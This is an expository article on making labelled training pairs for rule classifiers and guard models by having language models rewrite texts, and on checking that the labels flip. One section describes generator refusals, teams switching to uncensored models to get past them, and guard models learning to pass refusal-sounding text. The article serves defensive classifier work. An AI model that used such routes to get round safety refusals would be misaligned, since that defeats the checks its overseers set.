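# Making labelled examples of rule violations by having a language model rewrite text, and checking that the labels are right

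## Why a rule classifier needs matched examples

A rule classifier is a program that reads a text and decides whether it breaks a written rule. A rule states what content an operator does not allow, and a policy is a set of rules. For example, a company might set the rule "do not state a specific dose of a prescription medicine" for a general-purpose chatbot. "The usual dose of amoxicillin is 500 mg three times a day" is a violating example because it breaks this rule, while "The usual dose of amoxicillin is on the label your pharmacist gave you" is a compliant example. To build a classifier for the rule, developers usually train a language model further on many labelled texts of both kinds.

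*Shieldstral* (2026), which describes a classifier of 3 billion parameters, treats the task as answering a yes/no question. The input consists of a general instruction (how strict to be, for instance), a question that expresses the rule, and the document. The model computes one raw score for the answer "yes" and one for "no", and a formula turns the two into a number between 0 and 1:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}}$$

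A score above 0.5 counts as "yes". The operator writes the question, so one model can handle many rules. Most earlier classifiers of this kind had a fixed list of harm categories, so they classified a text the same way whether it appeared in a tool for security researchers or on a mental-health platform.

Social media companies use such systems to moderate posts and advertisements. Meta said in June 2026 that AI already did half of its content review (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*). It wanted that share to pass 90% for some content formats by the end of the year (The News International, 2026, *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI*, citing the Financial Times). *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that employees told the Guardian the systems miss nuance, particularly outside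 English, and remove posts they should leave up. It also reports Meta's answer that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. Both accounts can be true, because a system can make fewer mistakes on average and still do badly on borderline cases.

The other main use is the guard model, a classifier that screens an AI system's inputs or outputs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), from Astroware AI, is an input guard. It checks the user's request before it reaches the chatbot and returns a verdict, and the application then blocks the request, lets it through or sends it to a person. Output guards often enforce rules that no general list of harms would contain. For example, one rule used in *BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) forbids a customer-service agent to disclose the GPS coordinates of individual employees.

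### Why labelled violations are hard to get

Mazza and Levi ran into the shortage when they looked for test data. They started with a benchmark of dialogues covering 278 rules and kept only the rules that had at least 20 annotated dialogues, including at least one violation. Two rules remained, with 34 and 22 test cases.

The shortage of labelled examples is worst when a rule is new. Ahmed, Qin and Huang (2026), of Meta AI, write in *Summarize, Judge, Refine* that platforms maintain hundreds of continuously changing policies, and that each change typically takes weeks of data collection, labelling and retraining. They add that making realistic violations, at least as video, raises ethical as well as technical problems. Real violations are also awkward to handle. A real breach of the GPS rule contains an employee's actual location, so a team that stores it and shows it to annotators spreads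 the information the rule protects.

Labels also go out of date when a policy changes. In *CaseLaw*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) had 20 expert moderators label 50,000 posts from the Chinese platform Xiaohongshu for hostility between men and women, on four levels of risk. A policy revision then changed the correct label of 10,000 posts whose content had not changed. Before the revision, a classifier fine-tuned for the task averaged 77.2% precision (of the posts it assigned to a level, the share that belonged there) and 76.6% recall (of the posts at that level, the share it found). After the revision, precision fell to 65.1% and recall to 65.6%.

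An operator could give the rule to a large language model instead of training a classifier. In *GMP* (2026), a March 2026 benchmark of more than 20 language models, even the strongest missed rare, high-risk content and had trouble with rules that contradicted what they had learned before. Newer models may well do better. Cost and speed are more lasting problems, because a guard has to run on every interaction. Mazza and Levi therefore want a small classifier trained for the one rule, and training it requires labelled examples.

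### Learning the topic instead of the rule

Suppose a team collects 100 violating texts from a medical chatbot's logs, each with a medicine and a dose, and 100 compliant texts from conversations about cooking, travel and homework. A classifier that flags every text with a medicine's name gets all 200 right. Training favours whatever separates the two labels, and in this data a medicine's name does that as well as a dose. The classifier also gets a perfect score on any test set drawn the same way, so the team won't see the error until the classifier is in use and blocks "The usual dose of amoxicillin is on the label your pharmacist gave you", which names a medicine but gives no dose.

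Replacing the 100 texts about cooking and travel with compliant versions of the violating texts makes each medicine appear equally often under both labels. Flagging every text that names a medicine then gives 100 right answers out of 200, no better than chance. Each violating text and its compliant version form a contrastive pair, meaning two nearly identical texts with opposite labels. They differ only in the stated dose, so a classifier must use the dose to tell them apart.

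A classifier trained on only one kind of matched pair can still learn shortcuts. For example, it might learn to flag any number followed by "mg". It would then flag "The usual dose of vitamin C is 500 mg a day", although vitamin C is not a prescription medicine. A compliant example that closely resembles a violation is called a hard negative, and good training data contains many of them.

Real projects have had this problem. An early design of *HaloGuard 1.0* translated only the harmful prompts into other languages, so the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script as a sign of danger. It flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with near-total confidence. Mazza and Levi found that 112 AI-written research plans, meant to show violations of instructions in general, all had the same fault, a missing closing tag. A classifier could have scored perfectly by checking only for that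 tag. They restored the tags, and an annotator then wrote a variety of other faults into copies of the repaired plans.

### People as editors

The idea of training on matched texts with flipped labels owes most to *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019). The researchers paid workers to edit film reviews, which were labelled positive or negative, rather than to label them. They asked each worker to make the opposite label apply, keep the text coherent and change nothing unnecessarily. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes" in a sports film into "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8.

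Two workers edited each of 2,500 reviews. The researchers read every result and rejected about 2%, mostly because the sentiment had not changed or the text was spam. Workers earned $0.65 per revision, which took about five minutes. The project also included a second task, on whether one sentence follows from another. The two tasks together involved 713 workers and cost $10,778.

They then trained several classifiers on original reviews, revised reviews, or both, and tested each classifier on both kinds. The table gives accuracy in percent for a support vector machine (SVM, here a linear model that weighs individual words), a Bi-LSTM (a small neural network that reads words in order) and BERT (a language model pretrained on a large body of text). Each cell lists accuracy on original test reviews first, then on revised ones.

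| Training reviews | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 / 51.0 | 79.3 / 55.7 | 87.4 / 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 58.3 / 91.2 | 62.5 / 89.1 | 80.4 / 90.8 |
| 3,400, half of each | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 / 60.9 | 86.3 / 68.0 | 93.2 / 88.3 |

The SVM trained on original reviews scored about chance on reviews that people had minimally edited to reverse the sentiment. More unmatched data barely helped. Trained on 19,000 originals, it reached 60.9% on the revised reviews, compared with 87.3% when trained on 1,700 originals and their 1,700 revised versions. The weights of the linear model trained on originals linked "horror" to bad reviews and "romantic" to good ones. Editors had no reason to change the genre when they made a negative review positive, so in the combined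 data each genre word appears under both labels and no longer predicts either.

The result has two caveats. Even without training on the pairs, BERT lost only about 5 points on the revised reviews, so a model with broad prior training seems to need the pairs less, at least for sentiment. The same workers also wrote the revised reviews for both training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning how those people edit. BERT could tell a revised review from an original 77.3% of the time. Tests on reviews from other sources suggest that this doesn't explain the whole gain. On Amazon product reviews, the Bi-LSTM scored 82.7% after training on the combined set and 65.9% after training on the same number of originals, though one of the five models did slightly worse with the combined set.

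Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, used the same kind of edit for testing. Start from a test example *x*. A contrast set is a sample of texts *x′* that lie within a small distance of *x*, normally chosen so that the correct label differs:

$$C(x) \subset \{(x', y') : d(x, x') < \varepsilon\}$$

Experts on each data set judged what counted as a small change, so in practice they needed no formula for the distance *d*. A classifier is consistent on a set only if it gets every text in it right, which is a far harder test than average accuracy. The researchers built such sets for ten existing data sets, and most took one to three minutes per edit. Performance fell on all ten, by as much as 25.7 points on a reading-comprehension task. On film reviews, BERT dropped from 93.8% to 84.2%, while people scored 94.3% on the originals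 and 93.9% on the edits, so the edited reviews were not simply harder to read. A contrast set can show that a classifier has learned the wrong thing, but not that it has learned the right thing, because nobody can write out every nearby text.

### Language models as editors

Gardner and colleagues advised against automating edits that change the label, because a program that can make them must usually be able to perform the task already. This objection was nearly decisive in 2020. In *NeuroCounterfactuals*, Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022) steered a language model to rewrite film reviews with the opposite sentiment. They allowed more than the smallest possible changes so that the text would be more natural and varied, and in some settings classifiers trained on the results beat classifiers trained on human edits.

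Current projects instruct a language model, the generator, to rewrite a source text, often a compliant one, so that it breaks the rule. This makes much larger datasets possible. *Shieldstral* used about 4.4 million generated samples, and the source data of *HaloGuard 1.0* include 155,769 harmless twins of harmful prompts. At the pay and pace of the film-review study, those twins alone would have cost about $100,000 and taken about 13,000 hours. A team can also generate violations of a rule that nobody has broken yet. Ahmed and colleagues trained a detector of misleading advertisements without any real violations, using generated text summaries of misleading ads instead. On violating ads, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, came within 0.2% (in relative terms) of the score of the version trained on all the data.

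The old objection is weaker now for two reasons. A large model that is too slow or expensive to run on every message can still write the training data for a small one. The generator is also given the label in advance, and writing text to fit a label may be easier than judging unfamiliar text. But the generated text may not fit the label, whereas a person who edits a review at least reads the result.

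### What a good pair must satisfy

A rewrite has to change the correct label. The amoxicillin pair meets this requirement because one sentence gives an amount and a frequency and the other gives neither. The flip rate is the share of rewrites whose correct label changed.

Little else should change. Both sentences begin "The usual dose of amoxicillin is", so a classifier can't infer the label from the medicine or the phrasing. The ideal is a minimal edit, the smallest change to a text that changes its correct label. If the violating version also ran to three paragraphs, a classifier could label the texts by their length. Length would then be an artefact, a feature that predicts the label in the synthetic data but is unrelated to the rule.

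The rewrite should break only the rule it is meant to break. Suppose the same policy also forbids discouraging people from seeing a doctor, and the generator writes "Take 500 mg three times a day and don't bother your doctor". The label is right, but the classifier may learn to react to the second half. *Shieldstral* addresses this by naming two neighbouring categories in each request, one the rewrite must fall under and one it must avoid. The evaluation data also pair neighbouring categories, with a text about physical violence set against one about kidnapping.

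Finally, both texts should be ones that could occur in real use. This can conflict with keeping edits small, since swapping one phrase can produce a sentence nobody would write. *HaloGuard 1.0* favours realism. The harmless version keeps the topic and much of the vocabulary of the harmful prompt, but becomes a request that a journalist, lawyer or clinician might plausibly send.

Of these requirements, the flip is the one most able to fail unnoticed. When a team tells the generator to break the dose rule, the rewrite's intended label is "violating" because of that instruction. The correct label is the one a careful reader of the rule would give, and label validity means that the two agree. If the generator writes "The usual dose of amoxicillin is a moderate amount several times a day", the intended label is "violating", but the sentence is compliant because it states no specific dose. In *People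 Make Better Edits*, Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023) had language models rewrite sexist and hateful posts, and assumed that each label had flipped because the prompts asked for it. They concluded that many edits had been too small to flip the label.

Such a mistake probably does more damage in a matched pair than in a single example. The classifier is trained on two almost identical compliant sentences with opposite labels, so it can learn only from a difference that does not matter. To catch these errors, a team can have the generator recheck its own work, have a second model judge the finished text, or ask people to label a sample. None of these checks will help much where the rule's wording is unclear. Careful readers could disagree about whether "between 250 mg and 500 mg" is a specific dose, and that text has no correct label until whoever wrote the rule decides.

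## How the pairs are generated

To make pairs for the dose rule, a team needs source texts, a precise statement of the rule, a prompt specifying what the generator should change and what it should leave alone, and a way to keep each pair together afterwards.

### The procedure

The best source texts need only small changes to break the rule. Adding a few words to a compliant reply about amoxicillin can make it break the dose rule, but a reply about pasta would need a medicine and a dose, and little of the original would remain. Texts from the chatbot's own logs also have the style of the texts the classifier will be used on. In *HaloGuard 1.0*, the generator writes both halves of each pair, but each call includes a real prompt as a guide to length, tone and vocabulary. These prompts come mostly from publicly available safety data sets, including 49,550 records from WildGuard and 30,006 from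 Aegis 2.0. *HaloGuard 1.0* samples evenly across the sources so that the largest does not set the style of the whole corpus.

Next the team writes out the rule with its exceptions. "Do not state a specific dose" leaves open whether a range counts, and unless the prompt settles this, the generator may treat ranges differently from one call to the next. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier that takes any written policy as input. They gave each policy four parts: a definition of the subject, a list of violations, a list of exceptions, and examples of borderline cases.

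Published policies rarely state their rules as single prohibitions. *POLY-GUARD* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to extract rules from more than 150 policy documents, then to split compound rules into single prohibitions and merge duplicates, which produced more than 1,000 rules. Splitting helps because a rule that forbids two things can be broken in two ways, and a rewrite that removes one violation can leave the other.

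The written rule can also include descriptions of the compliant texts that a classifier is most likely to mistake for violations. For arson, *HaloGuard 1.0* lists words that appear in both harmful and harmless requests, such as "accelerant" and "pour pattern", along with their legitimate uses, such as forensic work and teaching fire science.

The team also chooses a direction, from compliant to violating or the reverse, and lists what must stay fixed. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) gives a short list for the task of reversing a reviewer's opinion of one feature of a product, such as the battery. The generator must keep the name of the feature, change only the sentiment towards it, leave all other features and facts alone, and return a fluent, complete sentence.

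A prompt for the dose rule could look like this:

```
RULE: Do not state a specific dose of a prescription medicine.
A specific dose is an amount with a unit ("500 mg", "two tablets").
A range of amounts counts as a specific dose.
EXCEPTIONS: vitamins, medicines sold without a prescription, and the
contents of a package ("a box of 20 tablets").
```

SOURCE TEXT (keeps the rule):
The usual dose of amoxicillin is on the label your pharmacist gave you.

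TASK: Rewrite the source text so that it breaks the rule.
- Change as few words as you can.
- Keep the medicine, the tone and the language.
- Stay within five words of the original length.
- Do not discourage the reader from seeing a doctor, and do not break
  any other rule.
- Write something that a chatbot could plausibly say.
- If no small change would break the rule, write NONE.

Return exactly two lines:
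REWRITE: the new text, or NONE
CHANGED: the words you removed, then the words you added
```

A good answer is "The usual dose of amoxicillin is 500 mg three times a day." Without the option to write NONE, the generator would have to return something for every source text, and whatever it returned would be labelled "violating". The prompts published in *Shieldstral* and by Kang and colleagues don't include this option. A program can compare the two texts and use the second output line to check that the generator changed only the words it listed.

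A strict output format also keeps stray text out of the data. If the generator opens with "Here is a version that breaks the rule:" and a program stores the whole answer, the classifier can predict the label from the first line alone. Kang and colleagues therefore tell the generator to return only the modified text. The main *Shieldstral* prompt requires three labelled fields, one for the rewritten text in the language of the original and two for questions about it in English.

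Finally, a program stores both texts under one identifier:

| Pair | Text | Intended label | Origin | Rule version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dose-0417 | The usual dose of amoxicillin is on the label your pharmacist gave you. | compliant | chatbot log | 3 |
| dose-0417 | The usual dose of amoxicillin is 500 mg three times a day. | violating | rewrite | 3 |

A team can use the identifier to discard both halves of a pair when one fails a check, and to keep the halves from being split between the training and test sets. In the source pool of *HaloGuard 1.0*, 231,231 records have an identifier. The team can use the rule version to find the pairs it made under the old wording after a policy revision, such as the one that changed the correct label of 10,000 Xiaohongshu posts.

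### How much of the text stays in place

Published recipes differ most in how much of the source text they preserve. The *Shieldstral* prompts preserve very little. For training data, the generator turns a safe text into an unsafe one that fits the target category but not its neighbour. The categories come from a tree that ends in 73 narrow categories. A simpler prompt lets the generator choose any kind of harm that fits naturally. None of the prompts requires a minimal change, and for some source texts a minimal change would be impossible. For example, the generator has to turn the question "Can people really control gravitational forces with their minds?" into a text about physical violence.

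For evaluation, a third prompt has the model write two unsafe versions of the same source text in one call, and the classifier has to answer the same question about each. For the pair on violence and kidnapping, the question is whether the text describes deliberate physical harm. The safe source text is not part of the pair, so these pairs test whether a classifier can tell one harm from another, not whether it can tell a violation from similar harmless text. The prompt also tells the model not to use any term related to the target category in the second version. This keeps the label clear, but a classifier that only looked for violent words could get many of the pairs right.

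*HaloGuard 1.0* instead keeps the vocabulary the same on purpose. It defines a harmless twin, or benign mirror, for every harmful subcategory, changing only the user's purpose. The harmless purpose must be one of nine: legal, historical, scientific, statistical, journalistic, policy-related, clinical or forensic, concerned with detection or enforcement, or etymological. The mirror of a request for help with arson might be "How do investigators tell from a pour pattern that someone set a fire deliberately?"

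Each mirror definition names a topic and four to six real statutes, court cases, agencies, data sets or incidents, so that the harmless requests are about something specific. A web search check found errors in about 3% of these references, and the developers corrected them. Each definition ends with an instruction to give no operational detail. If a subcategory has no mirror, the program that assembles the data stops with an error. The generator writes the harmful prompt and its harmless twin in a single call, in the same style. The two may have no sentences in common, so they match less closely than the amoxicillin pair.

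Kang and colleagues start from the rule alone. In the first prompt, they give the generator one rule and the name of a platform, and ask for ten posts that break the rule, in the platform's own format, some blatant and some veiled. In the second, they give it one violating post and ask for a safe version "with minimal changes". The generator must keep the sensitive subject and give the post a clearly protective purpose, such as awareness, defence, education or satire, without adding a disclaimer. The resulting benchmark has more than 100,000 items in eight areas, from finance to social media.

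Changing a text's purpose makes it comply only if the rule depends on purpose. A rule against helping arsonists can treat a question about how an arsonist works differently from one about how an investigator works. The dose rule applies whatever the purpose. "For our pharmacology lesson: the usual dose of amoxicillin is 500 mg three times a day" is educational but still breaks it. Many operators' own rules are also about content, and a team with such a rule should tell the generator to remove the forbidden content and keep the purpose the same.

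A tighter recipe finds the offending words first and rewrites only those. Meisheri, Hassan and colleagues (2025), in *Disarming Strategic Text*, a workshop paper from Microsoft, applied it to advertisements and toxic comments. Several language models mark the words that cause the violation, and the method uses the passages on which they agree. A model then rewrites those passages into compliant alternatives under the guidance of the policy, and a final check discards rewrites that did not flip the label. The sentiment method described above works on passages in the same way and writes the operation out as a formula. Split the text *x* into the words to the left of the passage, the passage *s* itself, and the words to the right, and let ⊕ mean joining texts together:

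$$x = c_{\text{left}} \oplus s \oplus c_{\text{right}} \qquad\longrightarrow\qquad x' = c_{\text{left}} \oplus s' \oplus c_{\text{right}}$$

The generator sees the whole text but writes only the new passage *s′*, and a program copies the rest. This keeps the context unchanged, which telling the generator not to change it would not guarantee. In the violating amoxicillin sentence, *s* is "500 mg three times a day" and *s′* is "on the label your pharmacist gave you". A whole phrase is also easier to replace naturally than a single word. In a review, "lasts all day" can become "drains quickly", which swapping one word for its opposite would not produce.

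The passage the model marks determines what the classifier learns from the pair. In "The usual dose of amoxicillin is 500 mg three times a day", the model could mark either the amount or "amoxicillin". Replacing "amoxicillin" with "vitamin C" also makes the sentence compliant, but the classifier then learns that the kind of medicine matters, rather than the amount. The rule has both conditions, so the training data should contain both pairs.

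Some violations have no offending passage. Ahmed and colleagues, for example, count an advertisement as misleading if the page it links to contradicts it, though each text may break no rule when read alone. The method also works only for rewriting violating texts into compliant ones, because a compliant text contains no offending words to find.

FIZLE and FLARE are general methods for reversing the label of a text in any classification task, and both can also locate words before rewriting. FIZLE comes from *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024). In its guided form, the model first lists the words that matter most for the current label, then uses the list to rewrite the text. In its naive form, the model rewrites the text without this step. The naive form flipped more labels but stayed less close to the source text. *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes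 FLARE as three steps in which the model identifies the underlying features of the text, finds the words connected with each feature, and changes those words as little as possible. In the amoxicillin sentence, the feature might be "gives an exact amount" and the words connected with it might be "500 mg".

With FIZLE, the model may list words that had little to do with the label or do not occur in the text. *FitCF* (2025) tries to avoid this by taking the words from a classifier already trained for the task, using standard methods that score how much each word contributed to the classifier's decision. The drawback for rule enforcement is that a new rule has no trained classifier yet, and an existing classifier may rely on the wrong words. For example, if it flags every text that mentions amoxicillin, FitCF will select "amoxicillin". Wang and colleagues distinguish rewrites that explain a classifier,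 which have to flip its prediction, from rewrites meant as training data, which have to flip the true label.

### What each direction costs

Compliant source texts are usually plentiful, which is the main reason to turn them into violations. Ahmed and colleagues start with real, honest advertisements. They give a large model the advertisement, the page it links to and the policy, and the model writes altered summaries of them. In the misleading variants, it adds a contradiction between the advertisement and the page, an exaggerated promise, or a button that leads somewhere unexpected. It also writes harmless paraphrases and borderline variants with subtle discrepancies, so each advertisement yields four to six new examples. The same model then labels each variant. Borderline variants need this step because the instruction to write one does not imply either label.

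Rewriting compliant text into violating text is harder for the generator, which has to invent the forbidden content and make it believable. The violating half of each pair also tends to be synthetic and the compliant half real, so the classifier may learn to recognise the generator's style. Including harmless paraphrases by the same model reduces that risk. Writing both halves in one call, as in *HaloGuard 1.0*, removes the difference, but the pair then contains no authentic text.

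The generator may also refuse to write a violation. Refusals should be rare for the dose rule, since the usual dose of amoxicillin is in any reference book and only this operator forbids stating it. They are a bigger problem for rules against weapons, fraud or encouraging self-harm. *HaloGuard 1.0* used language models to translate its English prompts into 46 languages, and the models typically refused 5% to 20% of the harmful prompts in each language. Translation only restates an existing request, so models asked to invent violations might refuse more often. Refusals also skew the data, because they remove some of the harmful prompts, probably the most serious ones, but leave the harmless twins.

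Some refusals end up in the data as examples. During the same translation work, a model refused in Swahili, and a filter that looked for English phrases missed the refusal, which was then labelled harmless. The developers now convert every output into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compare it with the embeddings of 16 typical refusals. Refusals in various languages had a similarity of 0.85 to 0.95 to the closest of these, and translations had 0.40 to 0.61, so a cut-off of 0.72 separates them well. It is harder to catch a model that complies but writes something milder than requested, because the result looks like an ordinary example.

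Many teams get around refusals by using a model without safety training. Kang and colleagues had uncensored or weakly restricted models write their violations. But a model's willingness to write a violation doesn't guarantee that the label will be correct. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) reports an experiment in which uncensored models reworded 200 posts from the forum 4chan that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged as harmful. The tool flagged 184 of the new versions, so 8% lost the flag even though the models only had to preserve the existing harm.

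Using different models to write the examples for each label can also create a false cue. Some guard models read a chatbot's replies, and their developers often use a safety-trained model to write the harmless replies and an unrestricted one to write the harmful replies. The safety-trained model tends to refuse harmful requests. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) finds that in two such training sets, WildGuardMix and GR-Train, refusal phrases in replies to harmful requests occur almost only under the harmless label. A guard can then learn to pass anything that sounds like a refusal. The remedy is to have one model write both the harmless and the harmful replies or, as in the Aegis 2.0 data, to add harmless replies of many other kinds.

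When the generator rewrites violations into compliant texts, it doesn't have to produce anything forbidden, and it can work from authentic violations if the operator has any. Refusals become rarer but may not disappear, since the refused translations also involved harmful text that the model only had to process. The larger problem is finding violations to rewrite. If there are none, somebody has to write them first, and a model asked to do that may refuse.

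Compliant rewrites typically fail in two ways, and *HaloGuard 1.0* guards against both. If some forbidden content survives, the classifier learns that a violation is acceptable. If the generator removes too much, the text becomes so bland that no classifier would have confused it with a violation, and the classifier learns nothing from it about where the rule's boundary lies. For example, "Ask your pharmacist about your medicine" is compliant, but it is too bland to be a useful counterpart to the sentence about 500 mg.

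Rewriting compliant replies is the better choice for the dose rule because the logs contain many such replies and the generator should not refuse the task. A platform with an archive of real threats or scams would do better to start from those.

### Keeping the text and changing the rule

A pair can also consist of one text and two rules. Suppose a hospital runs a tool for its own nurses, with the rule "do not answer a question about a dose by pointing to the label". The sentence about 500 mg breaks the public chatbot's rule and keeps the hospital's, and the sentence about the label does the reverse:

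| Text | "Do not state a specific dose of a prescription medicine" | "Do not answer a question about a dose by pointing to the label" |
|---|---|---|
| The usual dose of amoxicillin is 500 mg three times a day. | violating | compliant |
| The usual dose of amoxicillin is on the label your pharmacist gave you. | compliant | violating |

The two cells in a column form the kind of pair discussed so far, and they teach a classifier the boundary of one rule. The two cells in a row have the same text but different rules. A classifier trained only on the first column could ignore the rule, since the text is enough to predict the label. When the training data includes all four cells, neither the text nor the rule is enough on its own, so the classifier has to compare them. Row pairs help only classifiers that receive the rule as part of their input, not those built for one fixed rule.

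Each training pair in *Shieldstral* combines one text with two different questions, whereas each evaluation pair combines one question with two different texts. The call that rewrites a safe text also produces a question about the target category and a question about a neighbouring one. For example, if the rewritten text encourages someone to burn a place down while people sleep inside, the answer to a question about encouraging physical violence is "yes", and the answer to the question about the neighbouring category is "no". The categories form a tree, and a text that violates a narrow category also violates the broader ones above it, so a program adds questions about those categories as further "yes" examples.

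The developers apply the same idea to existing public data sets, without rewriting any text. They pair a text that annotators marked as violent with questions about harms the annotators did not mark, or an attack on one group with a question about another group. This produces far more "no" than "yes" answers, so they repeat each "yes" example with differently worded questions. A "no" is wrong if the text contains the harm but the annotators did not mark it, as when a violent text is also hateful, so the developers use a language model to filter out such cases.

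Chakrabarti and colleagues built all their training data by pairing the same text with policies that disagree about it, a method they call Contradictory Example Training. Each item consists of a policy, a text and a label that is correct under that policy, so the same text is labelled violating in one item and compliant in another. For example, one hate-speech policy might prohibit even subtle slights against many groups, and another only violent threats against a few. A model that relies only on a general sense of hate speech will be wrong under one of the policies whenever they disagree, so it has to read the policy to label both items correctly.

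They began with a moderately strict policy for each of seven subjects, including harassment, self-harm and drug sales. From each policy they wrote four variants, from very permissive to very strict, by adding or removing prohibitions and exceptions. They worded these variants differently throughout so that the model could not recognise a policy by familiar phrases. For some subjects they then made three to five smaller variations of each of the five versions, for example by deleting one group from the list of protected groups. They left all other wording in these variations unchanged, so a few missing words are the only sign that the label has changed. This gave 15 to 25 policies per subject, all applied to the same texts.

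The method depends on policies that leave no room for interpretation. If a policy only prohibits "offensive content", the model can succeed by guessing what most people find offensive. To find and remove such vagueness the team developed a procedure called Binocular Labeling:

1. A person drafts a policy.
2. A language model, Claude 3 Opus, rewrites the policy in different words with the same meaning, and a person tidies the result.
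3. SafetyKit, a moderation tool based on GPT-4, labels a collection of texts twice, once under each wording.
4. People review only the texts on which the two sets of labels differ, and decide which label is more faithful to the original draft.
5. They use what they learned to clarify the policy, and repeat the process until the two sets of labels agree with an F1 score above 0.9.

This saves a lot of work because nobody has to read the texts on which the two wordings agree. But agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the paper defines a clear policy as one that independent readers would apply in the same way, and the procedure only tests whether one tool applies two wordings in the same way. If SafetyKit makes the same mistake with both wordings, its labels match, nobody reviews the texts, and the wrong labels stay.

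The need for clarity also limits which criteria can be used. Chakrabarti and colleagues left out every criterion that requires judging whether a claim is true or what its author intends. The two members of each pair in *HaloGuard 1.0* differ in the user's intention, so the two methods cover different kinds of rule.

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did the same for images, with a stricter labelling method. Three vision models record facts about each image, such as whether it shows nudity and whether the setting is medical, and the majority decides each fact. Each policy is a small program that takes these facts and returns "block" or "pass". A medical policy passes nudity in a clinical setting, while a policy for a family service blocks it, so the same photograph gets opposite labels. Because the labels don't depend on a generator following its instructions, a wrong label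 can come only from a wrong fact or a badly written program, and a person can inspect both.

Their training also uses the pairs as pairs. Ordinary training shows the model one example at a time and rewards the right answer to each. Song and colleagues add a term that compares the two halves. Let *q⁺* be the image with the policy that blocks it, *q⁻* the same image with the policy that passes it, and *s*(unsafe | *q*) the model's score for the answer "unsafe":

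$$L_{\text{pair}} = \max\bigl(0,\; m - [\,s(\text{unsafe} \mid q^{+}) - s(\text{unsafe} \mid q^{-})\,]\bigr)$$

The margin *m* is the smallest gap between the two scores at which the loss is zero. Suppose *m* is 1 and the model gives the photograph a score of 2.0 under the family policy and 1.6 under the medical one. The gap is 0.4, so the loss is 0.6, and training pushes the scores apart. A model whose score depends only on the nudity gives the photograph the same score under both policies, so its loss is always 1.

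This term seems to matter a good deal. Before the second round of training, the larger of the two models had an average F1 score of 72.9 out of 100. That round raised the score to 76.9 with the term and lowered it to 59.2 without it. Song and colleagues tested this only on images, but the formula doesn't depend on images or on a fixed input, so the violating and compliant sentences about amoxicillin could serve as *q⁺* and *q⁻* under a single rule.

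Changing the rule instead of rewriting the text keeps the text identical in both halves of a pair, so no trace of a generator in the text can reveal the label. It also allows the text to be a real one. A model may still learn shortcuts from the rules. In *CoPE*, for example, the permissive policies tend to have more exceptions than the strict ones, so a model might learn to associate a long list of exceptions with the answer "compliant". Song and colleagues shuffle the order and numbering of the policies during the first stage of training for a similar reason.

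The method cannot supply violations. It needs existing texts that fall between a strict and a permissive version of a rule, and Chakrabarti and colleagues chose their subjects partly because data of every intensity existed for them. An open call to murder violates nearly every version of a policy against threats, and a recipe for soup violates none, so neither text forms a useful pair. If a new rule has no known violations, a team still needs a generator to write them. The team can then attach several rules to each text, as in *Shieldstral*.

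## How small an edit can be before the label fails to change

The prompt for the dose rule tells the generator to break the rule and to change as few words as it can. These instructions conflict, because a generator that changes very little may leave the text compliant, while one that makes sure to break the rule may rewrite the whole sentence.

### Measuring flips and edit size

Papers on rewriting report two different quantities as the flip rate. Take *N* source texts *xᵢ* with rewrites *xᵢ′*, and let *f* be a classifier and *y* the correct label under the rule:

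$$F_{\text{model}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\bigl[f(x_i') \neq f(x_i)\bigr] \qquad\qquad F_{\text{label}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\bigl[y(x_i') \neq y(x_i)\bigr]$$

The symbol 𝟙 stands for 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if it is false. *F*<sub>model</sub> is easy to compute because a program can run the classifier on every rewrite. But training data requires rewrites that flip the correct label, and only *F*<sub>label</sub> counts those.

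Suppose *f* is the classifier from earlier that flags any number followed by "mg". Rewriting the compliant amoxicillin sentence as "The usual dose of vitamin C is 500 mg a day" changes the classifier's prediction but not the correct label. Rewriting it as "The usual dose of amoxicillin is two tablets three times a day" breaks the rule, but the prediction stays the same. A team that kept only the rewrites that change the prediction would keep the vitamin C sentence with a wrong label and discard the tablet sentence, the example that would most help correct this classifier. The measured rate of label flips also varies with the judge model, as Wang and colleagues found when they had different models judge the same rewrites.

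The simplest measure of an edit's size is the token edit distance, the smallest number of words that one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other:

$$d_{\text{edit}}(x, x') = \min\,(\text{insertions} + \text{deletions} + \text{replacements})$$

Turning "on the label your pharmacist gave you" into "500 mg three times a day" takes six replacements and one deletion, so the distance is 7. This measure ignores meaning. Adding "not" counts as one change, the same as swapping "big" for "large". Many papers therefore also report the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings *e*(*x*) and *e*(*x′*):

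$$\text{sim}(x, x') = \frac{e(x) \cdot e(x')}{\lVert e(x)\rVert \, \lVert e(x')\rVert}$$

Identical texts score 1, and texts with little in common score near 0. Neither measure depends on the rule, so a rewrite can score well on both and still have the wrong label.

Both measures also leave open how much of the change was necessary. Excess distance fills this gap by subtracting the distance to the nearest valid edit, where *d* is any measure of distance:

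$$\text{ED}(x, x') = d(x, x') - \min_{z \,:\, z \text{ is valid}} d(x, z)$$

An excess distance of 0 means that no smaller edit would have worked. Nobody can compute this distance exactly for ordinary text, because nobody can list every valid rewrite.

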